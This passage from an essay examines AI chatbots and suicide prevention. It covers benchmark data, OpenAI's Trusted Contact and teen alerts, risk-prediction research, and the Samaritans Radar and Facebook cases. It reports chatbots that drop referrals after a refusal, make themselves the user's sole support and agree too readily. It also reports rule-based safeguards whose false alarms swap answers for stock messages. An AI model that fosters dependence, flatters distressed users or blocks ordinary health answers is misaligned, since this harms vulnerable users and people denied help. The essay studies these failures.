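| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

A chatbot can be persistent without being good at persuasion. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its recommendation almost every time but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. A chatbot that drops the subject for a while also scores poorly, because the refusals ended at the first reply without a referral. Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to zero, yet it asked about safety in every reply after a refusal and brought up outside help again in about three-quarters of conversations once the subject had changed, much as a tactful friend might. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never brought up outside help again.

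A gatekeeper who hears "no" should find out why, since the person may be worried about the cost or the police, or may have had a bad experience last time. The fourth column shows that chatbots rarely did this, which is the most damaging result for the gatekeeper comparison. Even GLM 5.3, which asked most often, did so in only about one reply in eight. Chatbots also persisted little longer when the danger was more serious. On average, they kept recommending help through 3.0 refusals after a person expressed a wish to be dead and 4.3 after a person stated an intention to act.

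The simulated user never softened or explained anything, so chatbots that asked about obstacles got no useful answer. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models directly, without the instructions and safety filters that a company's own app may add. Neither limitation explains why the models so rarely asked about obstacles. Kaveladze and colleagues worried about chatbots that give a crisis-line number and withdraw. Most of the chatbots Nepal and colleagues tested offered to keep talking, and many of them stopped trying to involve anyone else.

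### Replacing people, agreeing too much and wearing down

One objection to an assistant that stays in the conversation is that the person may keep talking to it instead of turning to other people. Nepal and colleagues found that the chatbots that stopped suggesting referral soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. When a user told Claude Opus 5 that they would rather keep talking to it, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The reply is kind, but a gatekeeper is supposed to connect the person with other people. Saltz and Leibowicz note that keeping a conversation going can be a product goal, so companies may also have a commercial reason to prefer such replies.

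People can come to depend on crisis lines too. A Missouri counselor described regular callers who use 988 "almost like we're their friends". But a crisis line has other callers waiting and counselors whose shifts end, while an assistant is always available. Nepal and colleagues cite a survey in which people's intentions to seek help from chatbots for suicidal thoughts were largely unrelated to their intentions to seek it from people. This suggests neither that chatbots are replacing human help nor that they lead people to it. Researchers could find out by checking whether users had contacted anyone a week later, but no one appears to have tested which kind of conversation makes this more likely.

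Too much agreement is a central risk for a trained helper, because a helper who agrees with everything cannot persuade. Saltz and Leibowicz contrast chatbots with skilled clinicians, who accept that a patient feels like a burden and then ask to look at the evidence together. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which favor agreeable replies, so a model may accept the feeling without challenging the belief behind it. Training can correct for this to some extent, and most general assistants now avoid endorsing suicide. But dropping a referral because the user said no is also a form of agreement, and the newer models in Nepal's study did it sooner.

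Long conversations are the hardest problem for this approach. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, and Saltz and Leibowicz add that remembering past conversations can deepen dependence or keep a delusion going. QPR largely avoids this because a gatekeeper's conversation normally lasts no more than an hour and ends with someone else taking over. An assistant that talks like a gatekeeper but has no similar time limit or handoff is closer to an untrained confidant.

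Developers could add a separate program that reads only the latest messages, so it would be less affected by months of friendly chat than the assistant. It could prompt the assistant to ask again about safety or return to a plan the user had made. This would help the assistant notice danger, but the user would still need someone willing to take over.

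## The case for alerting a person the user has chosen in advance

An assistant that keeps a suicidal user talking still needs someone to hand over to. Users could choose this person while they are well, and the assistant could alert the person if the user later seems to be in danger. OpenAI added this option to ChatGPT in May 2026. It could bring in another person without sending strangers to the user's door, and on terms the user has at least partly set.

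### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract, after the hero of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release.

Psychiatric advance directives can apply the same idea to mental illness. Someone with bipolar disorder might agree to a hospital stay during a future manic episode, knowing that they will probably refuse it when the time comes. Whether the directive outweighs that refusal depends on local law. In Washington State, people can decide when they sign whether they can revoke the directive while they lack capacity.

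Even Thomas Szasz, who opposed all coercive psychiatry, proposed a "psychiatric will" in 1982 that would let people authorize or forbid forced treatment in advance. One can therefore object to rescue that others impose and still accept rescue that the person has asked for.

The main objection is that the person may refuse the alert once they are in crisis. A Ulysses contract gives their earlier wish priority over their present one. We usually follow the present wish, which is why people can call off weddings and rewrite wills. Mill thought nobody could validly sell themselves into slavery, because a person cannot use their freedom to give it up altogether.

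A defender can reply that Ulysses foresaw his own begging, so the crew learned nothing new when he begged. This reply works when the refusal comes from the crisis that the person predicted. It fails if a woman named her husband as the person to alert and has since left him because he hit her. Her refusal then rests on something she did not know when she agreed, and a helper who alerts him anyway is not carrying out her wishes.

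Advance consent still gives a helper more to go on than a crisis counselor usually has. The helper doesn't need to treat the wish to die as proof of incompetence, because the person has already said how they want others to respond to that wish. The consent is also explicit, whereas defenders of 988's policy infer consent from the act of calling. A text message to a friend takes away far less freedom than slavery or even a night in hospital, so it needs less justification.

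### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI announced Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026 for adults with personal accounts. The announcement and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, set out these steps:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, giving an email address and, if they like, a phone number.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. They do not need a ChatGPT account.
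3. Software monitors the user's conversations for signs of a serious risk of suicide.
4. If the software finds such signs, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact themselves and suggests ways to begin.
5. Trained reviewers assess the conversation, ideally in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the situation may be serious, ChatGPT alerts the contact by email, text, WhatsApp or a message in the app.

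The alert contains no transcript. In OpenAI's sample message, the contact learns only that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern" and that the system may have misread the conversation.

The contact then has much the same job as a gatekeeper. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide, listen, offer to call a crisis line together and agree on a time to talk again. It also advises them to call emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger.

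### What the user controls and what OpenAI decides

The user chooses the contact and can remove them at any time. The warning before the review also protects consent. OpenAI promises that nobody will review the conversation for this purpose or alert the contact unless the user has been warned. The warning gives the user a chance to tell the contact first, in their own words.

Trusted Contact is closer to a standing permission than to a strict Ulysses contract, because users can remove the contact even in the middle of a crisis. This largely answers the worry about overriding a present refusal, but it also makes the feature least reliable for someone determined to keep others away. OpenAI does not explain whether removing the contact after the warning stops an alert that reviewers are already considering. It also does not offer a stricter version for people who want to bind themselves in advance.

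OpenAI decides when to send an alert. Users agree to alerts about a "serious safety concern", but they cannot say what should count as serious for them. A psychiatric directive can be much more specific, for instance by listing the signs that a person's illness is returning. The scope of the alerts is also a little unclear, since the announcement refers to self-harm and the help page to suicide. Some people injure themselves without wanting to die, and they would probably want to know whether OpenAI might tell someone.

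OpenAI also can't know whether people were well when they signed up. A Ulysses contract has authority because the person who made it was thinking clearly, which is why some directives require witnesses. This matters less for Trusted Contact because a user who regrets the choice can undo it.

An alert to a friend can still lead to a police visit. A contact who reads that a friend has discussed suicide, and then cannot reach them, has little information for judging the danger and may reasonably call for help. The user has agreed to the alert but not necessarily to a police visit. OpenAI recommends that users talk to the contact before adding them, and that conversation is a good time to ask the contact to come over before calling anyone else. Users might also be better off if they could choose in advance to share a few details, such as whether they have already hurt themselves. OpenAI withholds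 these details to protect privacy, but some people would rather share more with a friend than have the police involved.

An hour's delay may be acceptable for someone who has been getting worse for weeks, but it is far too long for someone who has already hurt themselves. The contact may also be asleep when the alert arrives. OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service and that they should not rely on it alone.

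### Whether people find it and use it

Chatterjee (2026) reported in September, four months after the launch, that ChatGPT's crisis feature was hard to find and that someone in crisis might have trouble setting it up (*NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*).

A trusted contact may take days to accept, so setting one up during a crisis would often be too late. People need to do it while they are well, but few people who are well look through a chatbot's settings for help with a future suicidal crisis, so it is a serious flaw that the feature is hard to find. Psychiatric advance directives have a similar problem, since many more patients want one than have one. ChatGPT could raise the subject itself, for example when a user who mentions a past suicide attempt is calm and talking about how they got through it.

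As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people have named a contact, how many alerts it has sent or what happened afterward. It bases its case for the feature on expert guidance that social connection protects people against suicide. That guidance supports having close relationships, but it does not show that a message from a technology company will get a friend to help in time.

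### Parental alerts

Teenagers cannot use Trusted Contact. Since September 2025, OpenAI has instead let parents link their accounts to those of children aged 13 to 17. According to *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a small team reviews the situation if OpenAI's software detects that a linked teenager may be thinking about self-harm. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text and phone notification, unless they have opted out. In August 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

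Mill did not apply his limits on interference to children, and Adam Raine's parents asked a court to require alerts much like these. OpenAI also accepts false alarms more openly with teenagers, reasoning that it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent. It promises adults a warning before the review but describes none for teenagers.

Even so, the system depends a good deal on the teenager's cooperation. To link accounts, a teenager has to accept a parent's invitation or send one, and OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* confirms that either can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. Parents cannot read the conversations.

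OpenAI has been less definite about calling the authorities. In September 2025, it said it was still working out when to contact police or other emergency services about a minor, and gave the example of an imminent threat to life when it cannot reach a parent. OpenAI was considering a step for minors that it ruled out for adults in 2025. It does not appear to have published who would decide or how long staff would first try to reach the parents.

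### When alerts did not reach parents

In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, published the most detailed outside test of these alerts, the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers posing as teenagers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived for any of them. Some of these conversations lasted up to an hour, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* by Fowler (2026), a journalist and member of the institute. The testers received four alerts in all, and only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

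OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to activate after a parent and teenager link their accounts, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that it had kept some of the accounts linked for long enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

The delay OpenAI describes may account for many of the missed alerts, but it also means that a parent who links the accounts one evening because they are frightened for their child may get no alert until the next day. Fowler writes that OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests.

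The institute suspects that the alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a teenager's messages are. That fits the results, but four alerts are too few to establish it. The test also cannot show whether an alert was missing because the software failed or because OpenAI's reviewers saw the conversation and decided it did not need one, though the parent gets no alert either way. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates, but says they have no control over what it publishes.

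An alert may never be possible for some teenagers. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 messages from accounts registered to adults, with strong hints that the user was a child. ChatGPT did not move any of these accounts to the teen version, even after testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13.

When no alert goes out, the teenager depends on ChatGPT's replies. After the teen version launched, ChatGPT more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult. But the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23% among messages that the institute's clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource.

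### The people who read flagged conversations

OpenAI only recently began having people review conversations about suicide. In August 2025, it described human review for users planning to harm others, while it directed suicidal users to helplines. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that earlier, when some users were having disturbing conversations with ChatGPT, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm.

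Public information about the reviewers' workload is worrying but vague. The Pulitzer Center investigation *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of people who have to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. OpenAI does not appear to have published the team's size or how often the team meets its one-hour target.

A rough calculation shows why the target could be hard to meet. Suppose that one in a hundred of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's 2025 estimate had a trusted contact, and that a reviewer spent ten minutes on each person. That would be 12,000 reviews a week, or about 71 an hour, which would keep 12 reviewers busy day and night. If all 1.2 million had a trusted contact, OpenAI would need about 1,200 reviewers on duty at all times. The software would presumably reduce the number by flagging only the more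 serious conversations, but false alarms would add to it. A very small team could probably manage only while few people used the feature.

Reviewers who fall behind may send alerts too late or read conversations too quickly to judge them well. OpenAI could let software send alerts without human review, which would be faster and spare users from having a stranger read their conversations. But then nobody would catch a mistake before a friend or parent received a frightening alert.

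The promise to warn users before anyone reviews a conversation presumably covers only these safety reviews. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people also read ChatGPT users' messages to improve OpenAI's models, and that the messages can include sensitive personal information. Users who decline to name a trusted contact for privacy reasons could therefore still have a stranger read their messages.

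### People with nobody safe to name

A system that alerts a friend is least useful to people without friends. Counselors in Missouri found that some callers had nobody to list in a safety plan, and those callers would have nobody to enter in ChatGPT's settings either. For other users, the people around them are part of the danger. A controlling partner might insist on becoming the trusted contact, and then receive a message whenever the person they mistreat seems desperate. The user could remove the partner, but the partner might notice, since OpenAI notifies contacts when they are removed.

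Teenagers have even less choice, because the alert goes to a parent or guardian. A teenager whose parents would throw them out for being trans, or who is suicidal because of what happens at home, cannot choose an aunt or a teacher instead. They can refuse to link the accounts or unlink them later, but then no adult will get an alert.

People may also have friends but not want them to know they are suicidal. Sophie Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from her parents and her best friend. If ChatGPT had invited her on a better day to choose one of them as an emergency contact, she might have agreed, or she might have declined for the same reasons she kept silent. Naming a trusted contact is easier than telling that person everything, so there is some hope that people like her would do it.

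Being a contact can be a burden too. A friend may receive the alert in the middle of the night, fail to reach the user and later blame themselves for the user's death. OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe, and they can decline the role or leave it at any time. Some will sensibly do so, and the user will need to find someone else. A crisis line might agree to act as the contact for users who can't find anyone, and phone them after an alert, but OpenAI currently lets users name only an individual adult.

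## Whether anyone can tell who is about to attempt suicide

A crisis counselor who sends the police and an OpenAI reviewer who alerts a friend both act on a judgment that someone is in danger. The counselor's judgment is harder, because 988's policy depends on whether the person is likely to attempt suicide very soon. If nobody can judge that reliably, helpers can't tell which people the argument for rescue applies to, even if the argument is sound.

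When a caller says they have already hurt themselves, the counselor doesn't need to predict anything and only has to decide whether to believe them. The hard cases are people who want to die, and perhaps intend to, but have not yet done anything.

### Risk factors and clinical judgment

Researchers have spent decades looking for characteristics that predict suicide, such as depression or a previous attempt. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of this work. Each study had followed people over time to see who went on to have suicidal thoughts, attempt suicide or die by suicide. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for each outcome, and it had not improved over the 50 years.

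These studies rarely combined several risk factors, and they lasted almost ten years on average. A diagnosis of depression can hardly show in which week of a decade someone will be in danger, whereas a counselor may hear that a person means to die tonight. The meta-analysis therefore shows that a list of characteristics is a poor reason to send anyone to someone's home, but not that counselors do no better than chance. *Recent advances in understanding and managing self-harm in adolescents* explains that many of the same characteristics are found in people who aren't suicidal, so any standard assessment of imminent risk will wrongly flag many people as about to attempt suicide.

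Most people whom professionals consider at high risk do not die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, a founder of the Los Angeles center, that three or four in every hundred would die by suicide over the next couple of years. In *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, Carter, Milner and colleagues examined risk scales, which are questionnaires that sort patients by risk, and found that 5.5% of the patients rated as high risk died by suicide.

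Clinicians who meet the patient don't always do much better. *Machine learning models boost clinicians' ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital that compared clinicians' risk ratings for 89,957 patients with later emergency visits for suicide attempts. Some of the ratings were no better than chance. The researchers then built statistical models from all 87 items the clinicians had recorded. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.87 for outpatients, 0.79 for inpatients and 0.76 in the emergency department. The clinicians had apparently collected useful information but not made full use of it in their ratings. But a clinician who rates a patient as high risk will usually try to help, and if the help works, the rating will look like a mistake.

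### Prediction from health records

Franklin and colleagues recommended that researchers turn to computer models that combine many risk factors. Two years later, *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 such models, tested on more than 14 million people in total. Most of the models classified people well overall. But for most models, only 1% or less of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

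A model can rank people well by risk and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags, as can happen with a medical test for a rare disease. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports that the 5% of mental health visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts. Yet only 5.4% of the patients in this group attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26% died by suicide.

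More complex models have predicted suicide attempts only slightly better. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared a simple model with a combination of several models that used much more detail about the timing of events. When each flagged the 1% of mental health visits it rated riskiest, the simple model caught 16.0% of the attempts in the next 90 days, and 10.4% of its flags were correct. The complex one caught 18.2%, and 11.1% of its flags were correct.

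Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They found 167 models, of which only 14 had been tested on a separate group of people, and five of those performed well. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using such models to predict repeat self-harm, but the researchers consider the evidence behind this advice very limited. They also note the argument that mental health services must somehow decide who gets scarce treatment, and currently rely on clinicians' subjective judgment.

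This disagreement is partly about what happens to people with high scores. If five in a hundred will attempt suicide within three months, it makes sense to offer all hundred more treatment, since most of the other 95 are probably unwell too. Sending the police to all hundred would make much less sense, and the police could not know from a three-month forecast which night to come.

### Why crisis centers differ

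If counselors could reliably recognize imminent risk, centers with similar callers should send help about equally often. In 2007, four centers in the American network supplied data on 42,242 calls. They sent emergency services on 2.4% of the calls, but Drapeau notes that the rate ranged from 0.5% at one center (44 of 9,707 calls) to 8.5% at another (280 of 3,283). For calls from worried friends, relatives and strangers, the rate ranged from zero to 20.1%.

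A caller's chance of getting a visit may therefore have depended heavily on which center answered. But the differences between centers may also reflect different callers, since some centers might have received more calls from people in acute danger and fewer from regulars who were lonely. Centers also differed in what else they could offer, and a counselor who can send a mobile crisis team has less need of an ambulance. These data also predate the network's common policy, so some centers may have recognized the same danger as others but been less willing to override a refusal.

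To separate judgment from differences between callers, researchers would have to give several people the same cases, as two recent studies of AI safeguards did. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, had five experienced psychologists read simulated conversations independently. They mostly agreed on whether a conversation contained a risk of harm, but less on when the risk appeared. When they disagreed on timing, they were about two messages apart on average. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, had two trainees in clinical psychology rate the severity of 94 messages. They gave the same rating to 59 and were within one level of each other on 89.

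These readers disagreed much less than a seventeenfold difference between centers might suggest, though they were working from written categories. A one-level disagreement can still matter a great deal if the top rating means sending the police and the next one down means giving out a phone number. Two clinicians can also agree that someone is about to attempt suicide and both be wrong.

### An illustrative calculation

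An AI company would have to find the same rare cases among far more people, most of whom are in no danger. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem.

Suppose an assistant has one billion weekly users, of whom 10,000 will attempt suicide within days. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 9,000 people who will attempt suicide but also flags about one million who won't, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the reviews take about 84,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for roughly 2,100 people.

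| Share of people about to attempt suicide whom the detector catches | Share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Hours of review a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 84,000 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 84,000 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9,000 | 100,000 | 8.3% | 9,100 |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% | 1,600 |

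Catching every person at risk would hardly improve the share of flags that are right. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but even if the detector wrongly flagged only one person in 100,000, about half of its flags would still be wrong.

The assumption of 10,000 attempts may be too low. Card (2018) reports in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* that nearly 45,000 people a year die by suicide in the United States. At an estimated 28 attempts for every death, that is about 1.26 million attempts a year. The same rate in a population of one billion would mean about 75,000 attempts a week, and about one in 16 of the original detector's flags would be right. On the other hand, no detector can catch people who give the assistant no sign of what they intend, so the assumed 90% detection rate is probably optimistic.

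The figure of a million false alarms is fairly realistic. At OpenAI's estimated rate, 1.5 million in every billion weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of these people are suicidal and count as false alarms here only because they are not about to make an attempt.

This is why the answer depends so much on what the company does with a flag. In the original example, there are 111 wrong flags for every right one, so acting on all of them does more good than harm only if the benefit to one person outweighs the combined harm to 111 others. Asking in the chat whether the user is thinking of suicide easily passes this test, because the question takes a few seconds to answer and many of the people who get it by mistake will be unhappy enough to welcome it. A police visit passes only if it helps the one person at risk more than 111 times as much as it harms someone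 who didn't need it. With the best detector in the table, there is about one wrong flag for every right one, so the benefit would only have to exceed the harm.

A company could therefore set a different threshold for each step, with a low one for asking and a much higher one for alerting a friend. Human reviewers could also screen out fiction, song lyrics and jokes. But they would still have to work out which of the remaining users, most of them truly distressed, would attempt suicide that week, and research on clinicians gives little reason to think they could.

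### Tests of AI risk recognition

Unlike a model that uses health records, an assistant can read what the person is saying now. But Saltz and Leibowicz point out that past attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide, and most AI systems have no access to this history.

In 2025, McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions about suicide at five levels of risk. None of them directly answered any of the very-high-risk questions, according to HealthDay, but they were about as likely to answer a high-risk question directly as a very-low-risk one. Petrova (2025) describes the same pattern, with good results at the extremes and inconsistent ones in between. Most of the difficult decisions about rescue fall in that middle range. The test measured whether chatbots answered a single question, not whether they could tell how much danger the person asking was in.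 Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

Recognizing a good reply to a suicidal person is a different skill, and an earlier test by McBain and colleagues (2025) suggests that models learned it sooner. Two of the three models judged which replies were appropriate at least as well as mental health professionals did, while the third, Gemini, did about as well as untrained school staff.

In a larger and more recent test concerning teenagers, Mock, Chen and colleagues (*SAFE-Teen*, 2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots, using scenarios written by clinicians. In half of the conversations, the chatbot was told that the user was 13 to 17 and that it should put safety first. These instructions reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but with or without them, the chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases. That 52%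 is probably higher than the failure rate for a single conversation, because a chatbot failed a scenario if it failed any of several versions of it.

The chatbots rarely failed because they missed the sign altogether. Some of them save the reasoning they produce before replying, and Mock and colleagues had another AI model check that reasoning. When a teenager's opening message included any warning sign, these chatbots left it out of their reasoning only 1% of the time. In another 30% of cases, they mentioned it but did not treat it as a risk.

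Recognizing the risk was not enough either. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning did not identify the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not plan all the steps the clinicians wanted, and 14% when it included the full plan. The cases with a full plan may have been easier, and saved reasoning can be incomplete. But the gap suggests that better detection would do little for a chatbot that can't plan how to respond.

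### Too little and too much escalation

Most tests count only the dangers that a chatbot misses. Areias and colleagues, who work mainly for the digital health company Sword Health, also asked whether chatbots overreact. They built a safeguard in which one program reads each message in light of the conversation so far and flags possible danger. A second program checks the flagged messages for figures of speech and accounts of past events with no sign of current risk. If it confirms the danger, the safeguard gives the chatbot instructions for responding.

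The team tested the safeguard on 662 simulated conversations, 499 of which involved a risk of harm to the user or someone else. It detected 92% of the risky conversations and correctly identified 85% of the others as safe. Psychologists also rated whether replies to risky messages did too little, too much or about the right amount. With the safeguard, the estimated chance of a proper reply rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat, and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model. The chance of an excessive reply rose slightly for Qwen, from 6.5% to 8.1%, and did not clearly change for GPT-5-chat.

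Too little escalation was thus the more common error in conversations where the psychologists saw some risk. They did not rate escalation in the other conversations. "Escalation" here meant asking questions and offering crisis resources in the chat, so an excessive reply did not send anyone to the user's home.

These results cannot show whether the safeguard would work for a billion people. It did very well on self-harm, where its false alarm rate rounded to 0%. But a test of 300 safe conversations with no false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of 1%, or ten million people in a billion. Conversations about recipes and homework would presumably set off fewer alarms than the mental health conversations in the test, but a developer would need to check many thousands of them to know.

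Lyu and colleagues show how caution can increase false alarms. Their two trainee clinicians agreed on four rules for a chatbot's replies, including one that requires a crisis resource whenever a message signals a crisis. A language model answers factual questions about the conversation, and a program then applies the rules. If the model cannot determine a fact, the program assumes the worst. This method had a false crisis alarm rate of 48.1%, compared with 28.4% when the same model judged the conversations directly.

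With the rules, anyone can trace an alarm to a particular rule and fact, which is difficult with a model's overall judgment. The direct judge also wrongly required a crisis resource in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. When Lyu and colleagues showed the clinicians the false alarms caused by assuming the worst, both chose to keep that approach, although there was no evidence on whether it caught crises the alternatives would miss. Their choice is defensible if a false alarm only adds a phone number to a reply. In this system, a false alarm can also replace the whole reply with a standard message. After a revision of the rules and questions, the share of borderline health prompts that got the standard message instead of a reply rose from 6.0% to 16.0%.

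These tests compared AI models' judgments of a conversation with clinicians' judgments, and none measured whether real users later attempted suicide. A model with a perfect score would therefore only have matched clinicians, whose predictions are often poor.

### Samaritans Radar

Automated detection of suicide risk is older than today's AI assistants. On 29 October 2014, Samaritans launched Radar, a free app that searched Twitter for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to". When someone posted one, the app emailed any of their followers who had signed up for alerts. Radar was almost the reverse of OpenAI's Trusted Contact, because the follower chose to watch and the person being watched never agreed to it or received a notice.

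Within days, about 3,000 people had signed up and the app was monitoring more than 1.6 million accounts, over 500 per subscriber. Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014) warned that song lyrics and film quotes could trigger alerts, and that subscribers might miss a real alert among too many mistaken ones. In *Good Samaritans or sinister surveillance*, the journalist Isabel Hardman described an alert about a tweet on party politics and said she expected more whenever a politician warned of "electoral self-harm".

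Digiday, citing The Register, reported that only 4% of the flagged tweets had proved genuine. This figure is second-hand and covers only the first few days. It also can't be compared with the 0.9% calculated above, because the app looked for people who were struggling to cope, a much larger group than people about to attempt suicide.

Samaritans based the idea for its app partly on a 2013 study that found an association between rates of worrying tweets and suicide rates. Such an association can hold across populations even if hardly any of the tweets come from someone in danger, so it was weak support for an app that singled out individuals.

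The charity suspended Radar after nine days and closed it for good in March 2015, only partly because of the false alarms. A petition against the app, quoted in BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*, pointed out that stalkers and bullies could use it to find out when their targets were especially down. A more accurate detector would have been more useful to such people. Samaritans let organizations, and later individuals, opt out, but Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* explains that they had to write in and ask. People who had never heard of the app therefore could not opt out.

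### Facebook's detection system

Facebook began using AI to look for suicidal posts in 2017, after several people had broadcast their suicides live on the platform. It had far more data than Samaritans, and human reviewers checked what the software found before Facebook took any action. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) explains that the software looked at comments as well as posts, since a friend who writes "Are you ok?" may have noticed something the post doesn't show.

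The first versions produced too many false alarms to be useful, according to Card, then a director of product management at Facebook. Joking complaints about homework can contain the same words as a real statement of intent. The engineers had few examples of suicidal posts and an almost unlimited supply of ordinary ones, so the software could learn little about the difference. They made progress by training it on posts that users had reported as suicidal but Facebook's reviewers had judged harmless. The system also learned to use friends' comments to judge how urgent a post was. "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under the most serious posts, and "I'm here for you" under less urgent ones. An AI assistant has no such comments to learn from, because nobody else sees the conversation.

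If the reviewers thought someone was in imminent danger, Facebook could ask local authorities to make a welfare check, a visit to see whether the person was safe. MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) put the number at 3,500 in a year. This excluded Europe, where Facebook had not introduced the system, and checks that began with a report from another user. The figure shows only how often Facebook contacted responders, though Facebook's head of safety offered it as a sign of "how well the technology is working". A system with more false alarms could have reached the same number.

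Ten reports a day is very few for a company with about two billion users, so Facebook's reviewers must have been far more selective than the detector in the example, which flags a million people a week. Being so selective means that most people in danger get no visit. Even if all 3,500 reports were correct, they cover only a tiny fraction of suicide attempts, which may number more than a million a year in the United States alone.

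Nobody outside Facebook can say how many of the reports were correct. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* finds no public research on the system's accuracy or effectiveness, and notes that the police appear to carry out the checks. The *New York Times* obtained four police reports. In one case, according to Advisory Board's (2019) summary, officers made a woman go to a hospital for an assessment although she told them she was not having suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrist John Torous called the system "black box medicine". John Draper, who directed the national crisis line, praised Facebook for being ahead of other companies, though the line had received funding from the company.

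The woman may have been a false positive, or she may have denied her thoughts to avoid the hospital. Welfare checks are similarly hard to evaluate, because if someone does not attempt suicide after a visit, the prediction may have been wrong or the visit may have worked. Facebook could have learned more by recording what responders found, such as an attempt in progress or a person puzzled to see them. To measure how well it predicted attempts, it would also have needed to know what happened to people it flagged but did not send anyone to. Deliberately withholding help from some of them to find out would be very hard to justify.

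## What happens to people after emergency services are sent

No study shows whether sending help without consent saves lives on balance. To find out, researchers would have to compare deaths among people in similar danger, some of whom were sent help they had refused and some of whom were not. Nobody appears to have done this for any crisis line. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found only one randomized trial that measured effects after the call, and that trial compared four support programs and did not test dispatching emergency services.

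Gould and colleagues studied 491 calls from people at imminent risk but did not follow up with the callers, because they saw no ethical or feasible way to ask people in such danger to take part in research. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell whether the counselors judged the danger correctly or chose an intervention that worked.

If a caller will die of an injury without treatment, an ambulance that arrives in time clearly saves their life that day. It is much less clear whether they will be alive a year later, or whether a visit from emergency services helps someone who has not yet harmed themselves.

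### People whom others stopped

In 1978, the psychologist Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people who had been restrained from attempting suicide at one public place between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. For most of the 515, this contradicted skeptics' argument that people stopped in one place would simply go somewhere else.

Defenders of rescue often cite this result, but it does not show how many lives the restraint saved, because nobody knows how many of the 515 would have died without it. If 80% would have died, restraining them prevented about 380 deaths. If most would have turned back on their own and only 20% would have died, it prevented about 70. Seiden compared them with 184 people whom a hospital had treated after other suicide attempts, but those people had also survived and received help, so the comparison does not show what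 happens when nobody intervenes.

Even without a proper comparison group, the study can disprove the sweeping claim that rescue only postpones suicide. If that were true, most of the 515 people would eventually have died by suicide. Their survival supports the argument that many crises pass and that someone kept alive through one may have decades left.

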